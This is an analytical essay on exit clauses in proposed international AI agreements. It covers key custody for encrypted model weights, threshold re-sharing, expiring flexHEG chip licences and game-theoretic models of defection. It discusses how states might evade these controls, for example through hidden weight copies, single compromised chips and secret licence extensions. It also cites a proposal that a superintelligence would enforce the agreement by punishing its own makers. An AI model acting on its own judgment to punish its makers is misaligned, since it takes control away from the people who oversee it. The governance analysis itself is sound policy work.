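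Under a treaty, the custodian's staff would have to control that limit and provide one of the two people from the first day of training. Few governments would welcome this in their most secret laboratories. *The Closing Window* also warns that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. The arrangement also could not cover models that a state had trained before it joined. Those models would matter less as better ones replaced them, so hidden copies should be most troublesome in the treaty's first years.

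Inspections could raise d, but the smallpox visits show that much depends on where inspectors may go. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list regular inspections of both repositories since 2009. WHO (2026) reports that the latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, found nothing that needed immediate correction. These visits check that the declared virus is held safely. Looking for undeclared virus would require inspections anywhere, at short notice and with no right of refusal, and Tucker thought it unlikely that any suspected country would agree to them.

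Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. An inspector who took the same approach to hidden copies of model weights would spend less time looking for files and more time accounting for the machines that could run them.

Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Alibekov's example is encouraging in one respect, since he revealed what no WHO survey had. But he did so only after the Soviet Union had produced the virus by the ton, and a weapons programme of that size needs many people.

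The more people know about a secret copy, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of detection is 10 per cent with five people and 87 per cent with a hundred. Running a large model takes more people than the few needed to look after a stored file, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose a copy in use than one in storage. Rewards and offers of asylum might raise the chance in both cases.

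Heavier penalties are simpler to write into a treaty. In the example, raising S from 15 to anything above 20 would deter the state. But the members have to be willing to impose the penalty on a powerful government, and North Korea's case gives little reason for confidence that they would be. The penalty also has to matter to a state that may be about to leave, so trade measures would probably work better than the loss of voting rights within the treaty.

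Punishing states on suspicion would undermine the deterrent. Suppose the members wrongly punish an honest state with probability f. Keeping a copy then raises the chance of punishment only from f to d, and the condition for keeping one becomes

qV > (d − f)S.

With f = 0.05, the extra expected penalty in the example falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and a state with nothing hidden has less to gain from staying honest. A treaty with heavy penalties would therefore need a high standard of proof, which would lower the chance of punishing a state that has a copy.

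It should also let governments report forgotten copies without punishment. Laboratories that belatedly found smallpox virus could destroy it or take it to a WHO centre. If they had faced a severe penalty, they might have kept quiet.

A hold rule with a path to recovery works on V instead. Suppose a leaving state would have a chance r of getting its key back promptly, perhaps by accepting inspections again. If it succeeded, a hidden copy would have been worth 1, as under a return rule. If it failed, the copy would be worth 10, as under a destroy rule. On average,

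V = 10 − 9r.

With the other numbers unchanged, the state stops gaining from a hidden copy once r passes about 0.28. The custodian could therefore remove the state's reason to hide a copy and still keep much of its own bargaining power.

The state has to believe in that path when it joins, years before it might need it. The smallpox repositories are a discouraging precedent. In 1999 India insisted that research on the live virus stop at the end of 2002 unless the World Health Assembly voted to extend it. In 2002 the Assembly extended it with no end date, and both repositories still hold the virus. A government that expected the other members to treat its key the same way would set r close to zero. The recovery terms would therefore need a deadline that those members could not vote to postpone.

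## Exit clauses in draft AI agreements

No treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI, but researchers have drafted exit terms for one. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares the awkwardness of settling exit terms in advance to that of discussing divorce before a wedding. The two most relevant proposals differ on the notice period before a state can leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would use the period to remove the leaving state's AI chips. Finke would keep it short so that a state could leave in time to stay ahead of a rival outside the agreement.

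### A year's notice and no chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the institute's draft. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, while a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training), a limit that some models already public in 2025 had exceeded. Members would also move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use. Members could keep running existing models.

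Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and includes a supreme-interests clause much like the NPT's. A state that wants to leave must give the technical body 12 months' notice but, unlike an NPT member, does not have to explain its decision to the Security Council.

During that year the state must help the technical body and the Council's members certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems" after it leaves, including any systems above the agreement's limits. It must either move its declared chips and its chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. Unlike a nuclear supplier's right of return, Article XV would apply to a state's chips regardless of who made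 them.

A year is probably long enough for the physical work, since the draft gives members only 120 days to find and gather their chips. A state that refuses to cooperate is a greater difficulty. It would be in breach, because it remains a party until the year is over. But Article XV does not make withdrawal conditional on certification, so the state could keep its chips, wait 12 months and leave the agreement.

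Article XV also leaves small groups of chips in the country. By the draft's arithmetic, a group of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit, and ten such groups linked together would need about ten weeks. Members promise not to link them, but that promise would presumably end when the state withdrew. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once members have registered the larger groups.

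### Production caps, remote shutdown and force

Other parts of the draft are meant to make withdrawal less dangerous. Article VI lets the Council cap yearly AI chip production. Members could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but they could not build up a stock that would shorten their breakout time after leaving. The Council would have to approve transfers of chipmaking equipment by consensus and consider whether the recipient might withdraw. Scher and colleagues are stricter about this equipment than about chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. They especially worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

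Article VII lists methods of checking how members use their chips, including hardware that would let the Council switch chips off remotely when it could not verify compliance. The draft does not require this hardware, and Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take another two to five years to develop.

A more basic problem is that Article III requires the Council to reach consensus on every active decision. If China gave notice of withdrawal, the United States would need China's vote to switch off Chinese chips. China would presumably lose its seat once it left, but by then its engineers would have had a year to work on disabling the switch.

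Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It replaces the two-member Council with one of 15 members, which takes most decisions by majority, so a single departing power could not block them. The withdrawal article is almost the same, but this version lacks the cap on chip production and the remote shutdown. So neither text has both a power to switch off chips and a voting rule that would allow its use against the United States or China.

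If all this failed, Article XII would allow "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. A single member could take them without the Council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would come first. Article XV confirms that a state could still face protective actions after it withdraws. The evidence would not have to show the state's intent, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

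Members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate protective action, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise. The legal basis for a strike on it would also be doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members cannot remove a non-member's protection under the Charter by agreeing among themselves.

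Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the strikes are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China, whose departures would matter most, left an AI agreement.

### Data centres abroad and keys abroad

In their notes on Article XV, Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip facilities, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could be designed to work only with continuing approval from several states. States could also put important AI infrastructure in other countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if its owner withdrew.

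Putting a data centre abroad would have a broader effect than putting a key abroad. A state that lost its key on leaving would still have its chips at home and could start training a new model, but if its main data centres were in another country, it would lose the chips too. Observers could also watch a data centre being destroyed, whereas nobody can prove that a custodian has erased every copy of a key.

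However, the owner would have to trust the host country a great deal. A host that confiscated a working data centre would gain valuable chips and perhaps a usable model, so it might be tempted to find fault with the owner. A custodian that kept a key could not run the model unless it also had the encrypted file. Threshold sharing can also divide a key among five governments, whereas the government hosting a data centre could seize it or give it back on its own.

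The owner could also copy the model home over the network before giving notice. Confiscating the data centre would then deprive the owner of the chips but not the weights. To prevent this, the members would have to encrypt the model and control the key, even with the chips already abroad. Key custody might therefore be more useful as an addition to foreign data centres than as a substitute for them.

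### Four months to stay ahead of an outsider

Finke imagines a five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit on training. If the members had not accepted any conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

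The four-month figure comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses the roughly four months that the quickest frontier facility to date took to build.

This reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let N be the notice period, B the time the outsider needs to build its data centre, and T₁ and T₂ the training times of the leaving member and the outsider. The member finishes first if

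N + T₁ < B + T₂.

If the two training times are equal, the notice period (N) has to be shorter than the outsider's construction time (B), so the limit is about four months. This assumes that the member has a data centre ready and gives notice on the day the outsider starts building. If the member took two months to detect the construction, the notice period would have to be less than two months. If it also had to build its own data centre at the same speed, it could not finish first even with no notice period.

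Finke points out that the estimate holds only if construction times stay as they are and the members cannot predict or prevent the outsider's growth. If the members tracked chip sales well enough to see the outsider's plans a year ahead, they could accept a much longer notice period.

Under Article XV, the leaving state would have no large group of working chips when its notice period ended, so T₁ would include the time needed to replace them, and the state would almost certainly lose the race. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they would have the members deny the outsider chips and, as a last resort, disable its data centre.

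Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and number of warships, and the controversies over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 to develop missile defences.

The naval treaty is mixed evidence for this advice. No party could leave before the end of 1936, and notice from any one party would end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty on the first possible date. Finke writes that several parties had by then violated the treaty in spirit or outright. An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause would also fall under the Vienna Convention's default rules, so its members might still disagree about whether a state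 could leave.

### Easy exit and hard exit

Four months is fairly short for an international agreement. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. Arms control treaties are a closer comparison, and many also have short notice periods.

| Treaty | Notice | Condition or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
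| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START I | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice during the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936 |

An easy exit can attract members. A government unsure how fast AI will develop, or whether its rivals will comply, may join only if it can leave when its assessment changes. But members gain less from each other's promises if any of them can withdraw in a few months.

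Koremenos and Nau link exit terms to the kind of cooperation involved, including whether governments will be tempted to abandon their commitments. Uncertainty about AI is a reason to make exit easy, but that temptation is a reason to make it hard. A minimum period of membership, as in the Paris Agreement, might be a reasonable compromise. It would reassure the other members at the start, when they give up the most, without binding a state indefinitely.

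Making withdrawal difficult can also lead a state to cheat. Finke expects members to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and in his scenario nobody could physically stop them. A state that gives notice at least warns the other members, which it would not do if it stayed in and secretly trained a model.

The more a state would gain by leaving a treaty, the harder exit needs to be. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, the main danger is that one will suspect the other of cheating, so the treaty needs good verification more than it needs to make exit difficult. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that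 states can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification and independent audits.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, is less optimistic about the incentives. He thinks a state or company that broke an agreement and built a well-aligned superintelligence could gain a tremendous advantage, so he wants a public understanding that anyone who does this should lose more than they gained. In his proposal, the superintelligence itself would enforce this. It would have learned of the understanding from its training data, and it could punish its makers or refuse to reward them.

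Manheim accepts that a badly aligned system might ignore the understanding, but argues that building such a system would be disastrous for its makers too. The threat would deter only governments that believed in it. The threat is also aimed at treachery, and a state that gave proper notice could say it had betrayed nobody. An exit clause would therefore help determine which withdrawals deserved punishment.

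The other members could apply the same principle without a superintelligence. As with hidden copies, the less likely they are to punish a state for leaving, the larger the penalty has to be. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the penalty has to be more than twice what the state gains by leaving.

Such heavy penalties might keep governments from joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* describes the same problem with fines, which deter cheating but may discourage participation, and recommends better detection because it deters cheating without discouraging participation. Better detection would not deter withdrawal, because a state that leaves announces it. Members would therefore have to weigh how well a penalty deters withdrawal against how much it discourages joining.

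An online commenter called the withdrawal terms in the institute's draft underdeveloped and doubted that a superpower would accept them. The commenter noted that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, even though the United States would have given up its own. A co-author of the draft replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and that negotiators would probably argue over them at length. The co-author had little confidence in the specific terms but thought that other incentives would do much to keep countries in the agreement, because members would have access to chips for running existing models, while outsiders would go without or risk having their AI activities disrupted.

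Article XV would probably bind smaller members that import their chips much more effectively than the United States and China, the two states at the centre of the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips and that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. If the United States left, the remaining members could not easily deny it chips.

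### Inferring a rule for keys

Neither version of Article XV mentions decryption keys, nor does Manheim. Finke mentions keys only when describing other writers' proposals. Any rule for the keys to encrypted models must therefore be inferred from these texts' provisions on other matters.

Article XV seems to rule out giving a leaving state the keys for the most capable models. The state must be unable to deploy any system above the agreement's limits, so a custodian could not return the key for such a system, even if the state had lawfully run it while a member. The custodian could still return the key for a smaller model. The draft's two options for chips, approved foreign control and permanent disablement, correspond to holding a key and destroying it.

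Keys would also make Article XV easier to enforce. Removing a country's chips takes months and needs its cooperation, but a custodian abroad could freeze a key on the day it received notice. The freeze would have to be automatic. If it needed a decision by the Executive Council, the United States or China could veto it, just as either could veto the remote shutdown of its own chips.

The technical body would be a poor choice of custodian. Article IV lets it demand copies of models from monitored training runs, including finished models, and Article XV does not provide for what happens to those copies when a state withdraws. If the body also held the keys, it could run that state's models. The treaty could prevent this by giving the keys to a separate institution.

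Scher and colleagues focus on training because the models of 2025 did not seem capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control its use too. Key custody is one way to control use, so the later governments start negotiating, the more likely they are to need a rule for keys.

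Losing a key would be the kind of penalty Manheim wants only if the locked model were worth more to the state than what it expected to gain by leaving. A state that left to use that model would lose most of what it hoped to gain. But a state that left to build a much better model might consider the old one a small loss, and the loss would shrink as the model aged.

Finke's clause supports a rule that returns a state's keys when it withdraws. If a state leaves to stay ahead of an outsider, keeping its best model locked would put it at a disadvantage when it most needs the model. But his terms also reflect the assumption that members cannot stop one another, so a state complies mainly to protect its reputation. If the members held one another's keys, they could enforce a longer notice period, though only for the locked models.

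The five-year term matters even more for keys. Suppose the custodian returned every key when the agreement expired. A state that wanted its model back could stay until the fifth year and then refuse to extend the agreement. Under a destroy rule, a state that left in the fourth year would permanently lose a model it could have recovered by waiting another year. A hold rule could avoid this by returning the key at the end of the original five-year term. That date would have to stay fixed, because otherwise the remaining members could keep the key for another two years by voting to extend the agreement.

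## Chip licences that expire without other states' signatures

A chip's owner controls what signals reach it, so a state that had left an agreement could block a remote shutdown order by cutting a cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip stops unless someone renews its permission to run, so cutting the cable would not keep it running.

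Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, base an international agreement on expiring chip licences. A state that left the agreement would keep its AI chips in its own buildings but would need other governments' signatures every few months to keep using them. This would close a gap in model locking, which lets a state that has left run its encrypted model on the authorised chips it already has.

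### How an update works

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a flexHEG processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the chip's secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. The processor's firmware (its built-in software) would contain the agreed rules. These might cap the size of a training run, or require the chip to encrypt model weights so that only certain other flexHEG chips could decrypt them.

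Only the approvers, a small group of major states or blocs, could change the rules. Each has a private signing key, and the manufacturer stores the matching public keys in every flexHEG processor. When the approvers agree on an update, each signs it. The chip's operator loads the update, and the processor checks the signatures against its stored keys, counting each approver once. In the basic version of the agreement, the processor installs the update only if every approver has signed.

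Each update also expires, after three months in Aarne and Petrie's example. If the operator doesn't install the next update before a timer inside the device runs out, the chip locks down or falls back to a restrictive set of baseline rules. Operators can carry updates in by hand, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no outside connection.

The first updates might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones might last longer. Longer-lasting updates are more convenient, but they give a departing state more time with working chips. An update's life could be measured with a real-time clock or, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions, a counter of the chip's working cycles. With a counter, a state could leave thousands of chips idle while it was a member and save their running time for after it left.

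### What a locked chip can still do

The baseline rules limit how much power the approvers have over everyone else. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which first set out the design, suggested that every chip could always be allowed to return to such rules. Aarne and Petrie compare the rules to a bill of rights. The rules might allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, and might permanently allow particular workloads, such as running one approved model with its safeguards in place.

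For a state with a model in custody, the list of permanent exceptions could matter more than the exit clause. If its model were on the list, the state could keep running it after leaving but could not retrain it, which would give the state much of what it would get from a return rule. If the model were not on the list, the chips would lock with their decryption keys intact and a new signature would make the model usable again, similar to a hold rule. Breaking into a chip would erase its keys, as a destroy rule would, although other chips might still be able to decrypt the same file.

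Baseline rules are also hard to write. The approvers could not force anyone to update the rules, so a loophole would stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

### One approver against the rest

Aarne and Petrie considered letting a large majority change the rules. If an update required 7 of 10 votes, for example, a state would need 4 of its own to block it. If it had fewer, the others could slow down the type of chip it used most. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so their basic version requires unanimity. Under unanimity, new rules come slowly and are only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

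Because the licences expire and the approvers must be unanimous, any one approver could stop every flexHEG chip in the world within three months by refusing to sign. This is most dangerous if that approver has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips, since it could shut down everyone else's while its own kept running.

The proposed remedy is to require fewer approvers to extend the current rules than to change them. If one signature were enough for an extension, no approver could cause a shutdown alone by refusing to sign. But if all the approvers then agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer update existed. The table shows the trade-off with three approvers.

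| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could secretly keep old rules alive | Who could lock every chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one approver | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one approver |

A majority rule seems the least bad of these, though two approvers could still use it to extract concessions from the third. Chips could also report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them under the old rules in a secret data centre. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver cannot issue two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to future research.

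They also describe a version that avoids forced updates. The first rules would be very strict, and later updates could only loosen them, so users would install updates voluntarily. No approver could shut down anyone's chips, and a state that left would remain under the rules it had last installed. But the approvers could never tighten a rule that turned out to be too weak or force anyone to install a security fix.

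### What a leaving state could do

A state that is not an approver cannot change the rules on its chips by leaving. It could keep using them under the current rules until the licence expired, and perhaps longer. An extension is only a signed file, so if the approvers extended the rules for their own chips, the departed state could copy the file and load it too. To stop only that state's chips, the approvers would need licences tied to individual devices, or an update that excluded its devices by name. Aarne and Petrie treat device-specific licences as an optional extra and warn that the issuing authority could abuse them.

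A state that gave notice of withdrawal would still need licence updates until it was legally free to leave. It would need about four during the 12 months' notice in the institute's draft treaty, and at least one during Finke's four months. The treaty would have to say whether the approvers must keep signing during that time. If they could stop at once, giving notice would harm a state so much that it might prefer to cheat. If they had to continue, an update signed on the last day would keep the chips running for three months after the withdrawal.

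Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement that needs no foreign signatures. Each state would irrevocably commit its own chips to the rules for a fixed time and promise to renew the commitment well before it expired. A state that made a 12-month commitment and was due to renew it after eight months would give four months' warning by not renewing. This would enforce a notice period in hardware without letting anyone else switch off the state's chips. The state would be completely free once the commitment expired, so a custodian that wanted to restrict it for longer would still need to keep the model's key.

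A state that can make its own chips could also leave the treaty by resuming production of AI chips without flexHEG processors and gradually moving its work onto them. Aarne and Petrie think this would at least give the other members time to react. They add that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips in 2025, and that members could deliberately spread production so that no single state or bloc ever had one. A government that seriously hopes for chip independence would probably resist that, because it would lose its best means of leaving.

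### When the leaving state is an approver

A state that leaves the treaty stays on the list of approvers in every chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an update can change the list. If updates require unanimity, however, the departing state would have to sign its own removal. If it refused, a majority of the others could keep extending the current rules but could not tighten them, relax them or repair a flaw.

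The members would have to deal with this before anyone left. While all of them were still cooperating, they could sign an update that made an approver's signature unnecessary once its withdrawal took effect. But a chip cannot verify that a withdrawal is valid, so someone would have to certify it with another signature. If a majority of the remaining approvers could do this, they could also expel a member that had not left by certifying a false withdrawal. It would be safer for the court or panel that rules on disputed withdrawals to certify them.

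### Reissuing the shares of a key

The departing state may also hold one of the shares that the custodian's key was split into. Nobody can make it give back a share it has copied, but the other holders can issue themselves new shares of the same key, which is called re-sharing.

The 3-of-5 toy example used earlier shows how this works. The key was 9, and the shares, modulo 17, were 15, 8, 5, 6 and 11. Suppose the fifth holder, with share 11, leaves. The other four jointly choose a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 0, such as 5x + x². Each holder evaluates it with their own number (1 to 4) as x and adds the result to their share. Their new shares are 4, 5, 12 and 8. The key is still 9, because 3 × 4 − 3 × 5 + 12 = 9.

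The departed holder's old share, 11, no longer fits the new ones. Combining it with the new shares 4 and 5 would give the wrong key, 12. But if the first two holders had kept their old shares, 15 and 8, those would still combine with 11 to give the correct key, 9. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) notes that in a similar scheme, either set of shares can recover the secret.

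Re-sharing therefore shuts out the departed state only if enough of the others, here at least three of the four, erase their old shares. Without re-sharing, those erasures would have destroyed the key, but the new shares now preserve it. The members would still have to trust each other to erase the old shares. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) describes a way to prove deletion, but it relies on quantum states, so the holders could not use it on ordinary computers.

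*Pivot* (2026) describes a protocol that can also add new holders and change the threshold without anyone assembling the key. It needs only enough old holders to meet the old threshold. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if one or two states left, the remaining holders could therefore re-share the key without the departing states' help. Three states leaving together could rebuild every key split this way.

Under a 5-of-5 rule, which requires all five members' shares to use a key, the other four could not issue new shares without the departing state. That state could also lock them out of their own models by erasing its share. The members should choose a threshold they could still meet after losing one or two holders, and issue new shares as soon as a state gives notice of withdrawal.

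### Whether breaking the agreement would pay

So far the question has been what a state could do. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states or blocs to ask whether either would gain by breaking the agreement. It has three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the AI race, on a scale where staying in the agreement is worth 1.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI.
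- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and it does better to stay in if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The second figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncoordinated race would presumably be riskier. With these values, cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would need nearly three-to-one odds of winning to gain from breaking the agreement.

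If the risk is high enough, no head start makes breaking the agreement worthwhile. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the left side of the inequality is never more than U(W) × (1 − P(doom)). Cooperation holds at any P(W|D) when this product is below 1, which means when

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The risk has to exceed one third if U(W) = 1.5, and one half if U(W) = 2. Aarne and Petrie admit that this part of the model is unrealistic, because a state with a very large lead could reduce the risk by slowing down and taking more care.

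The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.11 |

Aarne and Petrie note that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10. At 2, a modest head start is enough to break the agreement. At 10, a state would prefer to race even if it expected to lose most of the time. The value of 1.5 is a compromise between valuing gains in proportion to their size and being nearly indifferent to further gains, and they have no data on which better describes real states.

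The same inequality applies to a state deciding whether to join. If the leading state had an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and U(W) were 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. A weaker rival could offer concessions to make membership worth more to the leading state.

### Changing the model's assumptions

Most governments would rather lose the race than see humanity go extinct, so treating both as worth 0 is too simple. If losing is worth 0.3 and extinction stays at 0, then with U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to about 0.68. The agreement becomes slightly more fragile because losing is less bad.

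*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between a race to superintelligence and a moratorium on it. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, which can be far worse than losing the race. If the disaster would be bad enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less bad, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, which is the situation Aarne and Petrie hope for. If it would be less bad still, both race. This is most likely when the two are almost level, so near-equality could make a treaty fragile as well as fair.

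*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a less hopeful model. A state that waits does nothing to lower the chance of global catastrophe, so even a much worse catastrophe would not persuade it to wait. Aarne and Petrie's inequality gives a similar result if the agreement fails to reduce the risk. Staying in is then worth only 1 − P(doom), the risk cancels from both sides, and the condition becomes U(W) × P(W|D) < 1. With U(W) = 1.5, P(W|D) must be below about 0.67, however dangerous AI is.

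The two models therefore differ mainly on whether the treaty works. Fear of catastrophe keeps a state in the treaty only if the state believes staying makes catastrophe less likely. That belief weakens, and the treaty with it, if a powerful outsider is racing or members suspect each other of secret projects.

### Enforcing rules or only checking them

An agreement could instead rely on verification alone. FlexHEG processors would then report how a state was using its chips but would not stop it from doing anything. This sounds less stable than having the chips enforce the rules, because a state could leave overnight.

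Aarne and Petrie tentatively reach the opposite conclusion. If one state breaks a verification-only agreement and the others detect it, they can respond immediately, because nothing restricts their chips either. The first defector gains little, and P(W|D) stays close to one half. But if the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way round them can race ahead while its rivals are still looking for one. A software flaw that unlocked a very large number of chips at once would be especially dangerous.

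Aarne and Petrie see two drawbacks to verification alone. If it collapsed, a sudden race could start, because every state would have many unrestricted chips ready. In the model, this risk helps sustain the agreement, because a higher P(doom) discourages defection, but the race would still be dangerous if a state defected anyway. Verification would also be too slow if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, though in April 2025 they did not consider that plausible.

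Their comparison is mostly about secret cheating. Enforced rules look better against a state that withdraws openly, because the other members learn that it is leaving while it is still under the restrictions, and its chips stop when the licence expires. A treaty could combine the two approaches by having the chips enforce the rules but letting the other members quickly lift the restrictions on their own chips once a violation is proved. The violator could not have a vote on that decision.

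### A leaver with a hidden copy

Custody of keys creates the same imbalance. Suppose two states' models are both locked and one state leaves the treaty. If it has no other copy, it loses its best model, while its rival can still negotiate with the custodian for access. Its chance of winning the race might then be only 0.4. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, so it stays.

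A state that has hidden a plaintext copy can start using its model at once, while its rival's is still locked. If this raises its chance of winning to 0.8, leaving is now worth 1.08, slightly more than staying. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that custody keeps honest states in the agreement and that the states that leave will mostly be those that cheated.

The other members could reduce the cheater's advantage by arranging to recover their own keys quickly. If that lowered the cheater's chance of winning to 0.6, leaving would be worth 0.81 and it would stay. A key treaty therefore needs both an exit rule and an emergency rule that lets the remaining members recover their keys quickly. However, a false alarm under the emergency rule could unlock every model in custody.

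The state would also need chips to run its copy. If the rules covered the use of models as well as training, flexHEG chips could block an unapproved model, so the state would need chips outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding such chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require fewer of them. They report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A finished model such as Kimi K3 can run on far fewer, so a state could run a hidden copy in a building that looked ordinary from above.

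### Doubts about remote enforcement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of controlling AI chips by how close they are to working. Expiring licences rate fairly well. Some commercial chips already contain parts of the necessary security, but a version that could resist a government that possesses the chip still needs research. Control shared by several states gets the lowest rating, "speculative". No one has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one of the signatories does not respond, as would happen if an approving state left the treaty and refused to sign.

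Remote disablement also gets the lowest rating for its political prospects, because many states would refuse to let foreigners switch off their computers. The IAEA has no comparable power over its members' reactors. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip can be shut off might make the idea more acceptable, but no one has worked out such a scheme in detail.

The taxonomy treats physical attacks as less of a threat. A state with a specialised laboratory could probe or alter the circuits of a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The state would do better to introduce a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie propose examining a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised chips, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

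Neither point does much to protect a locked model. A state would have to compromise a great many restricted chips to train a new frontier model on them, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it may need only one compromised chip to extract an existing model. The random check would catch a single compromised chip one time in a thousand. Chip licences are therefore better at limiting what a departed state can train than at keeping its old weights encrypted.

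Slowing chips down instead of stopping them would protect a locked model even less. The taxonomy describes a design by the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would have about as much computing power as a hundred licensed ones, which might be enough to run a large model for a few users.

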